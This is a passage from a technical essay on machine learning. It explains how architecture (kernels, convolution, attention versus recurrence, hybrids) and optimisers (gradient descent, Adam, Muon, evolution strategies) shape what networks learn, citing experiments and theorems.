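Both models improve at the same speed at the training points. But at x = 2, the curve's prediction rises four times as fast as the line's throughout training, so it finishes at 4 while the line's finishes at 1.

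### Fixed and changing kernels

K never changes in these two models because they are linear in their parameters, but in a neural network it usually changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this change vanishes in fully connected networks as the layers become infinitely wide. In that limit, a formula that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights gives the kernel throughout training. Each hidden unit changes less as the width grows, but together the units still change enough to fit the data.

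A fixed kernel makes training easy to solve. The errors on the training set split into separate patterns, each shrinking in proportion to e^(−λt), with a rate λ that the kernel determines. With two training points, the patterns are equal errors and opposite errors. The line has λ = 2 for both, while the curve has λ = 2 for equal errors and λ = 0 for opposite ones. If the label were −1 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1, the line would therefore fit both points, but the curve would stay at zero.

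The squared weights from the last section give a small example of a changing kernel, K = 4w₁x₁x₁′ + 4w₂x₂x₂′. In the run that started both weights at 0.0001, the two inputs count equally in the kernel at first, but by the end the second counts about 100 times as much as the first. Researchers call training with a changing kernel feature learning, or the rich regime, and training with a nearly fixed kernel the lazy regime.

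According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), which regime applies to a very wide network depends on how the scale of the starting weights, the learning rate and the width relate to each other. *Feature Learning Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) describes a 2021 result by Yang and Hu that, in the infinitely wide limit, the hidden activations stay constant under one parameterisation and learn features under another.

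Whether training is rich or lazy affects how much data a network needs. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) reports that networks judging whether two symbols were the same or different needed more examples as training became lazier. Rich networks formed an internal representation of sameness, while lazy ones relied on statistical associations. On other tasks, a fixed kernel performs almost as well as an ordinary network. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora and colleagues (2019) computed the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. It scored only 6 per cent below the corresponding finite network trained without refinements such as batch normalisation. Much of what that architecture contributes is therefore present in the kernel before training.

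### Weight sharing

Convolutional networks, the standard design for images during most of the 2010s, have two built-in constraints. Each unit receives input from only a small patch of the image (locality), and units at different positions use the same weights (weight sharing). As a result, when an object moves across the image, a convolutional layer's response moves with it.

A simple task shows the value of weight sharing. Each image has d pixels, all zero except one, which is either 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that pixel. A linear model with a separate weight for every pixel has the kernel K(x, x′) = x · x′. This is zero when the two images have their non-zero pixels in different places, so the model needs training examples covering all d positions to label every image correctly. If all the pixels share one weight, K(x, x′) is the product of the two images' pixel sums. It equals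 1 when the labels agree and −1 when they differ, so the model can learn the task from a single example.

*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) uses this task to explain a limit on fully connected networks of any depth and width. If the starting weights are Gaussian and the optimiser is ordinary gradient descent, rotating all the training and test inputs together does not change how the network predicts. Its predictions can therefore depend only on dot products between inputs. An image whose non-zero pixel is in a new position has a dot product of zero with every training image, regardless of label, so the network can do no better than chance on it.

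The gap is larger for a slightly harder task, in which the label indicates whether the first half of the inputs has a larger sum of squares than the second half. Fully connected networks need a number of examples that grows with d², while convolutional networks need only a constant number. The d² requirement holds for any learning-rate schedule, with or without momentum. Yet a wide enough fully connected network can represent every function that the convolutional one can. As with the sign-flip symmetry in the last section, the limit comes from the architecture and the training method together.

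### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which has much less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network. The transformer cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through layers of attention, in which every patch can draw on information from every other patch. At the start of training, the network has no information about which patches are next to each other and must learn this from data.

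"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" compared vision transformers with ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks, and trained both with the Adam optimiser. Which architecture did better depended on the amount of training data. A small transformer did much worse than a ResNet requiring similar computation when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million or more. With the full set of 303 million images, the transformers needed between a quarter and a half of the ResNets' computation to reach the same accuracy.

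The trained transformers had partly learned what convolution builds in. Patches in the same row or column had similar position codes, and some units in the early layers attended only to nearby patches. Later work supports the idea that the benefit of built-in bias depends on the amount of data. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) added a spatial preference to vision transformers and found only marginal gains for larger models trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. The same preference helped substantially when data for a new task were scarce, even in models with hundreds of millions of parameters.

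Transformers' advantage at large scale is less secure than it first looked. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) showed that a modernised convolutional network could compete with leading vision transformers. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images. Their best model reached 90.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet after about 110,000 hours of processor time. Published vision transformers had reached 90.2 per cent with an estimated 120,000 hours and 90.45 per cent with an estimated 280,000. Smith and colleagues concluded that there was no strong evidence that vision transformers do better in a fair comparison. Their comparison was not fully controlled, because it used other teams' published results and a convolutional network optimised for the processor they used.

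One accuracy figure can also hide differences between tasks. Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *nnFoundation*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer to fill in hidden parts of 2.1 million three-dimensional medical scans. The convolutional network was better at outlining organs and locating lesions, while the transformer was better at classifying scans, retrieving similar ones and supplying the image features for written reports. This training substantially improved the transformer's classification but left the convolutional network worse at classification than one trained from scratch.

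The two final models differed in more than architecture. The transformer had 674 million parameters, used the optimiser AdamW and took about 12,500 GPU-hours to train. The convolutional network had 102 million parameters, used stochastic gradient descent and took about 500 GPU-hours. However, an earlier comparison on roughly 630,000 scans gave each method 400 GPU-hours and found the same split between tasks, so the difference in compute is unlikely to fully explain the split.

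### Attention and fixed-size memory

Language model architectures differ mainly in how they store information from earlier text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attention layer stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. To process a new token, it computes a query, compares the query with every stored key, and returns an average of the values that gives more weight to those whose keys match the query best. The layer's memory grows with the length of the text.

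A recurrent layer compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size. In linear attention, one of the simplest modern versions, the state S is a table of numbers. With k, v and q for key, value and query, the layer writes to the state and reads from it as follows:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ = Σᵢ (qₜ · kᵢ) vᵢ

If all the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, a query equal to the third key returns exactly the third value. But only d keys can be perpendicular to each other in a space of d dimensions, so once the text contains more than d keys, each lookup returns a mixture of values.

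Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, derived a general limit by counting. When a recurrent model has to repeat a random string it has read, its output is determined by its state after reading. A state of b bits has at most 2^b possible values, so the model can correctly repeat at most 2^b of the D^L strings of length L from an alphabet of D symbols. For 300 random letters from a 26-letter alphabet, any recurrent model whose state holds fewer than about 1,409 bits fails more than half the time. A small transformer avoids this limit by finding where the last few tokens it wrote occurred in the original string and writing the token that came next.

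Jelassi and colleagues point out that this limit is rarely the immediate obstacle, since a state of just 1,000 32-bit numbers has room for about 2,000 tokens. They therefore tested whether models learn to copy when they have enough memory. On strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed a hundredth as many training examples as the best recurrent model. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, the recurrent models failed on strings only slightly longer, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually with length.

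Jelassi and colleagues also tested language models trained on the same text collection, the transformer Pythia and the recurrent model Mamba. They gave each model a list of names and phone numbers, then asked for one of the numbers. With 70 or more entries, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Mamba was slightly better at predicting ordinary text, so comparing average loss would have missed this difference. When the item to look for came before the text instead, recurrent models did very well, because they could discard everything that did not match.

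More recent evidence shows that the training data account for part of the gap. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, found that the number of associations a linear-attention layer can recall grows roughly in proportion to how many numbers its state holds, at about one association per 32 numbers. The number of trainable parameters made little difference. One layer of the size used in their language models learned to recall 3,442 of 4,096 pairs.

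Ordinary language training did not teach a linear-attention model to repeat long passages accurately. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested models on repeating a passage of 2,048 tokens, giving them the correct previous tokens at each step and scoring their prediction of the next. An attention model scored 95.4 per cent and a linear-attention model 56 per cent. At 4,096 tokens the linear model did barely better than if it had never seen the passage. After some training on copying, it scored 99.8 per cent at that length, with the same architecture and state size. In normal text, only about 1.7 per cent of tokens complete a rare pair that occurred earlier, so learning recall does little to reduce the training loss. When Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated sentences in the training text and gave more weight to predictions that needed distant context, the linear models matched a normally trained attention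 model on these tokens when the earlier occurrence was far back, but became slightly worse at predicting language in general.

### State tracking

Recurrent memory has an advantage when a task requires constant updating. If somebody repeatedly swaps cups and the model must say where each cup is at the end, it needs only the current arrangement to work out the next one, so a small state is enough. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that researchers use such rearrangements as a model task because, with five or more objects, every other problem in a broad family of tracking tasks can be converted into this one.

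A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, which limits how many steps can depend on one another. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, summarise theoretical work showing that, for this reason, transformers cannot reliably represent state tracking, such as following a series of swaps. Many recurrent layers also fail. Linear attention only adds to its state, and addition gives the same result in any order, so it cannot track swaps, whose order matters. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) showed that a linear recurrent layer can track rearrangements if the matrix that multiplies its state depends on the current input, and one such layer learned the task.

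Merrill and colleagues use a layer of this kind, a version of Gated DeltaNet. Apart from a gradual decay, it multiplies the state by I − 2βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, k is a key of length 1 and β lies between 0 and 1. Take k = (1, −1)/√2 and let β approach 1. The matrix becomes

| | |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

which swaps two entries. Any rearrangement is a series of such swaps. Without the factor of 2, the multiplication can only shrink part of the state and cannot swap anything. So a single constant in the architecture changes which problems the layer can represent.

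### Hybrid models

Since recall and state tracking favour different designs, many recent language models combine attention with recurrence. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes several arrangements. Jamba alternates attention and recurrent layers, Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer, and Falcon-H1 runs the two side by side within a layer. According to *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026), hybrids often match or beat attention-only models, although relatively few of their layers use attention.

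In one of the closest comparisons at large scale, Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a transformer with about 7 billion parameters, with recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. When the model runs, each recurrent layer needs about 1 MiB of memory, compared with 512 MiB for a full attention layer reading 32,000 tokens. On RULER, a test of long-text abilities, the transformer scored 95.8 at 4,000 tokens and the hybrid scored 92.8. At 64,000 tokens, when both used the same method of extending their range, the hybrid scored 76.9 and the transformer 70.9.

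A few training settings differed between the models in this comparison. The layers that the hybrid replaced could also attend to only the previous 4,096 tokens, so the long-text result does not show that the hybrid would beat a transformer with full attention in every layer. When Merrill and colleagues ran fully controlled comparisons on smaller models, the hybrids again learned more from each token. Merrill and colleagues also prove that hybrids can represent some problems related to running code that neither transformers nor Gated DeltaNet can represent alone.

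In hybrid models, attention layers and recurrent layers take on different roles. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls* tested hybrids that read a text and then answered a question with only one of their two memories intact. The models could not look up particular facts in the recurrent state. But *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the recurrent layers still contribute to retrieval by building the query that the attention layers use for the lookup. The same kind of recurrent layer can therefore learn a different job depending on the layers around it.

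### Do architectures converge?

These differences would matter less if large networks all learned similar representations (the lists of numbers they compute for each input). In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations become more alike and approach a shared statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence across architectures as overwhelming, but notes that researchers do not agree on what the representations converge to.

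*Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) cites a large comparison by Conwell and colleagues, in which convolutional networks and vision transformers with matched training predicted activity in the human visual system about equally well. The training objective and the images affected prediction accuracy more than the architecture did.

How much convergence researchers find depends on how they measure it. Neighbour overlap measures whether two networks place the same items close to a given item, while centred kernel alignment compares the similarities between all pairs of items. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected such scores for similarity that arises by chance. Neighbour overlap still increased with model size, but the increase in centred kernel alignment largely disappeared, so they limited the hypothesis to local neighbourhoods.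 *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction may have removed the increase because it was applied to the best match among many layers. Whether representations converge globally therefore remains unresolved.

A high similarity score need not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average alignment of 0.612 between trained models but 0.864 between models with random weights. Part of the similarity therefore comes from a shared architecture. The trained models agreed most in how they processed their inputs and diverged in the later computation that produces an answer. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found real convergence that depended on the architecture. In most of the models tested, it seemed closer to shared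 statistics of the training text than to an abstract model of the world.

Similar representations also would not guarantee similar abilities. Two networks can place the same words close together while only one can find a phone number in a long list. More data and better training can reduce that gap, as the copying experiments showed. But a recurrent model whose state has too few bits to store a random string cannot reliably repeat it, however long the model trains, because there are more possible strings than states.

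## How the choice of optimiser changes what is learned

A recurrent network's memory limit holds under any optimiser, but most networks can represent many functions that fit the same data. If only the update rule changes, while the architecture, data, loss and starting weights stay fixed, any systematic difference between the trained predictors comes from the rule. Experiments and proofs that make this comparison provide the best case for individuating learners by their update rules. They study the optimiser's implicit bias, which is a tendency, not built into the loss or the architecture, to reach some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

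### Two kinds of margin

The clearest results concern a linear classifier, which answers yes or no according to the sign of a score, w · x. Suppose each label y is 1 or −1 and at least one choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. Such data are called separable. The usual loss for one example is

log(1 + e^(−z)), where z = y(w · x)

A correct answer has a positive z. The loss falls towards zero as z grows but never reaches it, so training keeps making the weights larger. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any answers, so only the direction of w affects them. Many directions separate the data.

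Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that gradient descent tends towards the direction with the widest margin. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example, which equals the smallest z in the training set when w has length 1. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary, which have the smallest z, dominate the gradient and account for almost all the movement late in training. An example with z = 5 contributes about 147 times as much to the gradient as an equally long one with z = 10. Standard theorems guarantee that predictors with large margins generalise well, as *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains.

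This margin uses the Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of w. Another way to measure the size of w is the max-norm, which is the size of its largest single weight. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam tends towards the widest margin in the max-norm. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and updates the weight by

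wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η m / (√v + ε)

The proof omits the stability constant ε, which prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v removes most of the information about the size of each gradient, so all the weights move by similar amounts.

If the single data point x = (1, 2) from the section on update rules has the label 1, gradient descent starting from zero moves the weights along (1, 2). From the same start, Adam with ε = 0 moves both weights equally, along (1, 1).

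| Update rule | Direction of w | Euclidean margin | Max-norm margin | Label for the new input (1.5, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Adam, ε = 0 | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 3 | 1 |

Each rule's classifier has the wider margin in that rule's own norm, and the two classifiers disagree about the new input. They share an architecture, a loss, a starting point and a dataset, so they fail the map test only because of the update rule. Unlike the Euclidean norm, the max-norm depends on the choice of axes, so the rotation argument against fully connected networks in the last section applies to gradient descent but not to Adam.

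*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extended these results to a class of nonlinear networks. If the learning rate decays suitably and the direction of the weights converges, each optimiser ends at a point that satisfies the standard conditions for maximising the margin in its own norm. These conditions are local, so a larger margin may exist elsewhere. Gronich and Vardi also trained two-layer networks on 2,048 handwritten digits to tell odd from even. Gradient descent achieved the largest Euclidean margin, while Adam and a related rule, Signum, achieved the largest max-norm margins.

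### How long a bias lasts

These theorems describe where training ends up if it runs forever, and convergence can be extremely slow. For gradient descent, the gap to the widest margin shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

In practice, ε is small but not zero (10⁻⁸ by default in the PyTorch library). Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the denominator is nearly constant and Adam takes steps proportional to the gradient. It then tends towards the Euclidean margin, like gradient descent. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out how long this takes. If the step size shrinks like 1/√t, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to the square of log(1/ε), so reducing ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ requires about four times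 as many steps. The classifier itself changes much later, after a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, because the weights are already large and the new, small steps take a long time to change their direction.

Fan and Szepesvári tested Adam on eight artificial datasets with ε = 10⁻¹¹. When its updates differed from scaled gradients by only 6 per cent, more than 83 per cent of the gap in Euclidean margin remained. Two learners can therefore make nearly the same kind of update and still have quite different classifiers, because one followed a different rule earlier. In *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) saw the same two phases with more than two classes and considered the later phase unrealistically slow to arrive in practice.

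Batch size also matters. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, seeing one example at a time, converges to the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin, even when the stability constant ε is zero. Signum, which uses only the sign of each averaged gradient entry, converges to the classifier with the largest max-norm margin at any batch size. Signum therefore has one implicit bias in this setting, while Adam's depends on the batches, the data, ε and the length of training.

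### Muon

Muon is a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026), it has become a standard choice, and DeepSeek used it to train the language model DeepSeek-V4. Any gradient matrix is a sum of independent patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. In its ideal form, Muon sets all the non-zero strengths to 1, so weak patterns change the weights as much as strong ones. Fan and colleagues proved that, without momentum, this rule tends towards the widest margin in the spectral norm, which measures a matrix by its largest singular value.

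Computing the exact singular values at every step would be too slow. The original Muon code divides the gradient by its size plus a constant of 10⁻⁷, and then applies this polynomial to the singular values five times:

p(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that two shortcuts in Muon change the final classifier: adding a small constant to the gradient's norm before dividing by it, and applying a polynomial for a fixed number of rounds. When the gradient is far smaller than the constant, only the polynomial's first term matters, so five rounds multiply every singular value by about 485 (3.4445⁵) and leave their proportions unchanged. Muon then acts as gradient descent with a large learning rate and ends at the same margin. If the constant is zero but the number of rounds stays fixed, Muon may end at neither gradient descent's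 margin nor the spectral margin. In an example with two patterns of strengths 2 and 1, five rounds give the weaker pattern more weight than the stronger one.

The proof covers linear classifiers trained on the full dataset and requires a very small step size. With the default constant, the logistic loss and examples of length 1, the step size would have to be below about 10⁻⁹, although simulations with a step size of 0.05 moved in the same direction. Text can't be predicted perfectly, so a language model's loss never approaches zero, and this limit is a poor guide to ordinary language model training.

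Muon's behaviour earlier in training may matter more. In a two-layer linear network with small starting weights, gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one at a time, starting with the strongest. The time each takes to appear is proportional to 1/s, where s is its strength, so a pattern of strength 1 takes about four times as long as one of strength 4. Dragutinović and colleagues call this a simplicity bias because the network passes through simpler solutions on its way to complex ones. A simplified Muon learns all the patterns at once and at the same rate, so it trains faster but skips the simpler solutions.

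In one experiment, every training image contained a handwritten digit and a single bright pixel whose position also indicated the label. When the digit and the pixel indicated different labels in testing, convolutional networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) mostly classified images by the digit, while those trained with Muon mostly used the pixel. But the advantage of SGD depended on the data. When Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter in training, networks trained with Muon became better than those trained with SGD at recognising digits when the pixel was absent.

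Another experiment connected seven input sources to seven outputs through one shared layer, with the same simple task for every combination. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations. SGD and the simplified Muon both fitted these perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD also solved the other 35. It had found a shared representation, while the network trained with simplified Muon had memorised each combination separately. The result was similar when a small transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. With SGD, it could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, but with the full version of Muon it did this poorly.

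These tasks are tiny, and Dragutinović and colleagues do not claim that the results hold for large models. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports the opposite in language models and image classifiers, where features learned with Muon were more robust to corrupted inputs and more useful for new tasks than those learned with Adam or SGD. Both sets of findings are consistent with Muon learning weak patterns early, which can help or hurt depending on whether those patterns are useful or misleading.

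### Choosing an optimiser for its solutions

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers judge optimisers too much by their speed. They argue that different optimisers can produce different kinds of solution, and that researchers should design optimisers to get the properties they want. They support this with small experiments on forgetting, in which a network learns several tasks in turn and may lose the earlier ones.

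Pascanu and colleagues compared SGD and forms of Adam with Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradient for another. They shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits in three fixed ways and trained a network with one hidden layer on each version in turn. They tuned each optimiser separately and used ten random seeds, with the same starting weights for all optimisers within each run. After training on all three tasks, Shampoo had the highest average accuracy across them. The network trained with Shampoo also had an internal representation that occupied fewer dimensions, which would leave more room for later tasks.

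In a harder test, a two-layer network was trained on the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass over each pair. After training with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate did not help. With Shampoo, it also lost accuracy on the earlier pairs, but kept some.

Their other example concerns sparse networks, in which most weights are close to zero and can be removed with little harm. An existing method, Powerpropagation, encourages sparsity by writing each weight as a power of another parameter. Pascanu and colleagues propose changing the optimiser instead, by multiplying each gradient entry by a power of the weight's own size, so that small weights hardly move. They accept that a reparameterisation might achieve anything an optimiser can. They reply that some biases are easier to build into the optimiser, and that someone who fine-tunes an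 existing model usually cannot change its architecture but can still choose how to train it.

Pascanu and colleagues also point out that an architecture's theoretical abilities can be misleading, because training may never reach some of the functions the architecture can represent. For example, recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation, but gradients that fade over many steps may prevent gradient descent from finding the right weights. They describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. Their experiments show that the optimiser can affect forgetting in small networks, but they don't measure how large the effect is in deployed models.

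### The same error from different functions

Two different forecasts can have the same error, as 9 and 11 do when the true value is 10. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in forecasts of volatility, meaning how much a share's price moves in a day. They used data from 2000 to 2024 on companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. They paired each of four architectures with each of three optimisers (SGD, Adam and Muon), then trained each of the twelve combinations 13 times and tested it on 564,795 observations.

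Of the 66 pairs of combinations, 59 had no statistically detectable difference in average error. Because that test can miss small differences, Cortesi and colleagues also tested whether the errors were equal to within a set tolerance. Scores ranged from about 0.575 to 0.591, where lower is better. Thirty-one pairs passed with a tolerance of 0.005, and 45 passed with a tolerance of 0.01.

To test whether the optimiser itself changed the forecasts, Cortesi and colleagues then trained networks from identical starting weights on identical batches. In 11 of 12 comparisons, switching optimisers changed the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as retraining with either optimiser alone. The exception was the comparison of Adam with Muon on the transformer, where the two changes were about the same size. Predictions differed by 5 to 17 per cent of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the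 errors differed by less than 0.7 per cent. The networks also weighted past days differently. With Muon, one recurrent network gave considerable weight to days in the middle of its 100-day history, whereas with Adam it concentrated on the most recent days.

Such differences can affect decisions. When Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to choose portfolios, the amount of trading varied by up to 58 per cent between portfolios with similar risk-adjusted returns before costs. Many of these learners are therefore the same by the results test from the first section, although nearly all the optimiser pairs differ by the map test. However, the comparison does not isolate the update formulas, because each combination had its own tuned learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights). Share prices are also unusually noisy, so many different functions can have similar errors.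 A simple linear model with hand-chosen averages of past volatility scored 0.567, better than any of the networks.

The form of an optimiser can have effects that training speed does not explain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, tested this by comparing networks at the same training loss. They varied the power to which the update rule raises Adam's running average v. A power of 0 ignores v, ½ gives Adam's square root, and they also tested higher powers. In controlled tasks, most of the effect of the learning rate disappeared once the losses matched, but the power still affected how updates were shared among the weights.

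### Random networks that fit the data

None of these comparisons shows how much of a network's ability to generalise comes from the optimiser. Guess and check, the random search that Alexander and colleagues studied in matrix factorisation, can test this directly.

Earlier work had suggested that random networks which fit the data generalise about as well as trained ones. Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that SGD behaves roughly like random sampling from the networks that fit the data, as Peleg and Hein (2024) recount in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, but their approximation requires infinitely wide networks. In 2023, Chiang and colleagues used guess and check on real networks and found test errors similar to those of SGD. They concluded that solutions which generalise well take up much more of the space of possible weights than those that generalise poorly,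 and that the optimiser's bias is secondary.

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison between SGD and guess and check, and traced the similarity to the starting weights. They produced 2,000 networks with each method, using LeNet, a small convolutional architecture. Each network had to classify 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7 correctly. With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' work, average accuracy on new images was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for guess and check. With a standard initialisation, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD rose to 96.3 per cent while guess and check hardly changed.

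Large starting weights produce large scores, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as every training answer is correct. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD stops improving the network while the margin is still small. Guess and check is unaffected because, in this kind of network, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number changes the size of the scores but not the answers. When Peleg and Hein used SGD to train networks found by guess and check, nearly all of them improved, even though they already fitted the data.

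The training sets had to be small because guess and check quickly becomes impractical as examples are added. A function that assigned labels by coin toss would fit 16 examples once in about 65,000 attempts, and 32 examples once in about 4 billion. Peleg and Hein trained on at most 32 handwritten digits or 24 small photographs. For each training-set size, they collected 100 networks per method and repeated this with four different samples. They tested LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet, and varied the width and depth of each.

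| Change to the network | Trained with SGD | Guess and check | Peleg and Hein's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More width | Accuracy improves | Accuracy stays about the same | Bias of the optimiser |
| More depth | Accuracy stays the same or falls | Accuracy falls | Bias of the architecture |

Wider random networks were also just as likely to fit the data, but deeper ones were less likely to. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with more data. Guess and check improves with depth in matrix factorisation, so the result does not hold for every kind of network.

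The experiment is good evidence that the optimiser is not a minor detail, but it measured more than the "bias of the optimiser". SGD gained almost 13 percentage points from a change in the starting weights alone, so its advantage over random search depends on both the update rule and the initialisation. Similarly, width helps only if the optimiser can exploit it. When Peleg and Hein trained their narrowest networks on 400 examples, they found weights that generalised well. Good solutions therefore existed in those networks too, but SGD did not find them when it had only a few examples.

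### Training without backpropagation

Evolution strategies try random changes to the weights, as guess and check does, but they use the score of every attempt, including the failed ones. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. Many researchers had believed that evolution strategies could not work on models of this size. Developers usually do this kind of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which calculates gradients by backpropagation.

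In its basic form, an evolution strategy makes n copies of the model, adds a different list of random numbers ξᵢ, scaled by a small σ, to the weights of each, and measures how much reward Rᵢ each copy earns. It then moves the weights towards the changes that did well:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (η / nσ) Σ Rᵢ ξᵢ

This requires running the model n times per update, but it needs no backward pass and takes less memory because it doesn't store the intermediate results that backpropagation uses. The n runs are easy to spread over many processors. The method also works when the reward has no usable gradient, such as a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

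An evolution strategy is a noisy form of gradient ascent on the reward, although its code never calculates a gradient. For a smooth reward and small σ, the reward changes by about σ times the dot product of ξᵢ and the gradient, so the sum in the formula points along the gradient on average. The noise explains the earlier pessimism. With 100 copies of a model that has a billion weights, the cosine of the angle between one update and the true gradient would be about 0.0003, which makes them almost perpendicular. That matters less if most directions hardly affect the reward, because random movement along them then does little harm.

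Qiu and colleagues showed that an evolution strategy, a very different update procedure, can usefully adapt the same architecture. But their models had already acquired their general abilities in pretraining, so the evolution strategy adjusted a working predictor rather than building one from random weights.

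## One update rule with different data and training signals

A learner's training signal is the information it receives about how well it did. The evolution strategy that fine-tuned language models used one score for each answer, whereas during pretraining the same models had received the correct next word at every position in the text. Learners with the same update rule can also get their signal in very different ways. Some get it from a fixed collection of examples, while others produce their own examples as they learn.

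### Three ways to obtain an error

Textbook supervised learning uses examples that people have labelled, such as photographs marked "cat" or "not cat". Rothschild argues that labels matter because they let a learner score its current guess and correct it, so anything else that supplies a correction can replace them. He describes three cases, ordered by how much work the correction takes to produce.

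Training a language model takes very little labeling, because the text already contains the correct next words. If a model gives the actual next word a probability of 0.2, its loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, and a gradient step raises that probability.

Image generators need an artificial training task. The developer adds a known amount of random noise to a picture and trains a network to estimate that noise. The error is the difference between the estimate and the actual noise. The trained network can then make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

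Game players are the hardest case. A win or a loss arrives after many moves and does not reveal which of them were good. Temporal-difference learning turns this into a prediction problem by training the system to estimate how promising each position is. If V(s) is the estimate for the current position and V(s′) the estimate for the next one, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

where α is a learning rate. Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, and at 0.7 one move later. With α = 0.1, it raises the earlier estimate to 0.52. The last position of a game takes the real result as its target, and over many games this information spreads back to earlier positions. Tesauro used the method in a backgammon program in the 1990s, and DeepMind later extended the approach to video games, chess and Go.

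Rothschild concludes that one concrete learning rule works across all these domains. He contrasts this with Bayesian theories of learning, which are uniform only in the abstract because each domain needs its own set of hypotheses and starting probabilities. The contrast is weakened by the fact that a network's architecture helps determine what it can learn, much as the chosen set of hypotheses does for a Bayesian learner.

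Rothschild accepts much of this point. He says that convolutional networks and transformers succeed because of structure that no associationist psychologist imagined, and that engineers add an image generator's step-by-step removal of noise after training. He also concedes that anyone can recast almost any learning problem as a supervised one by inventing some score. The recasting is informative only if networks can then solve the problem. As an example of failure, he says that general-purpose networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of moving bodies without built-in special help.

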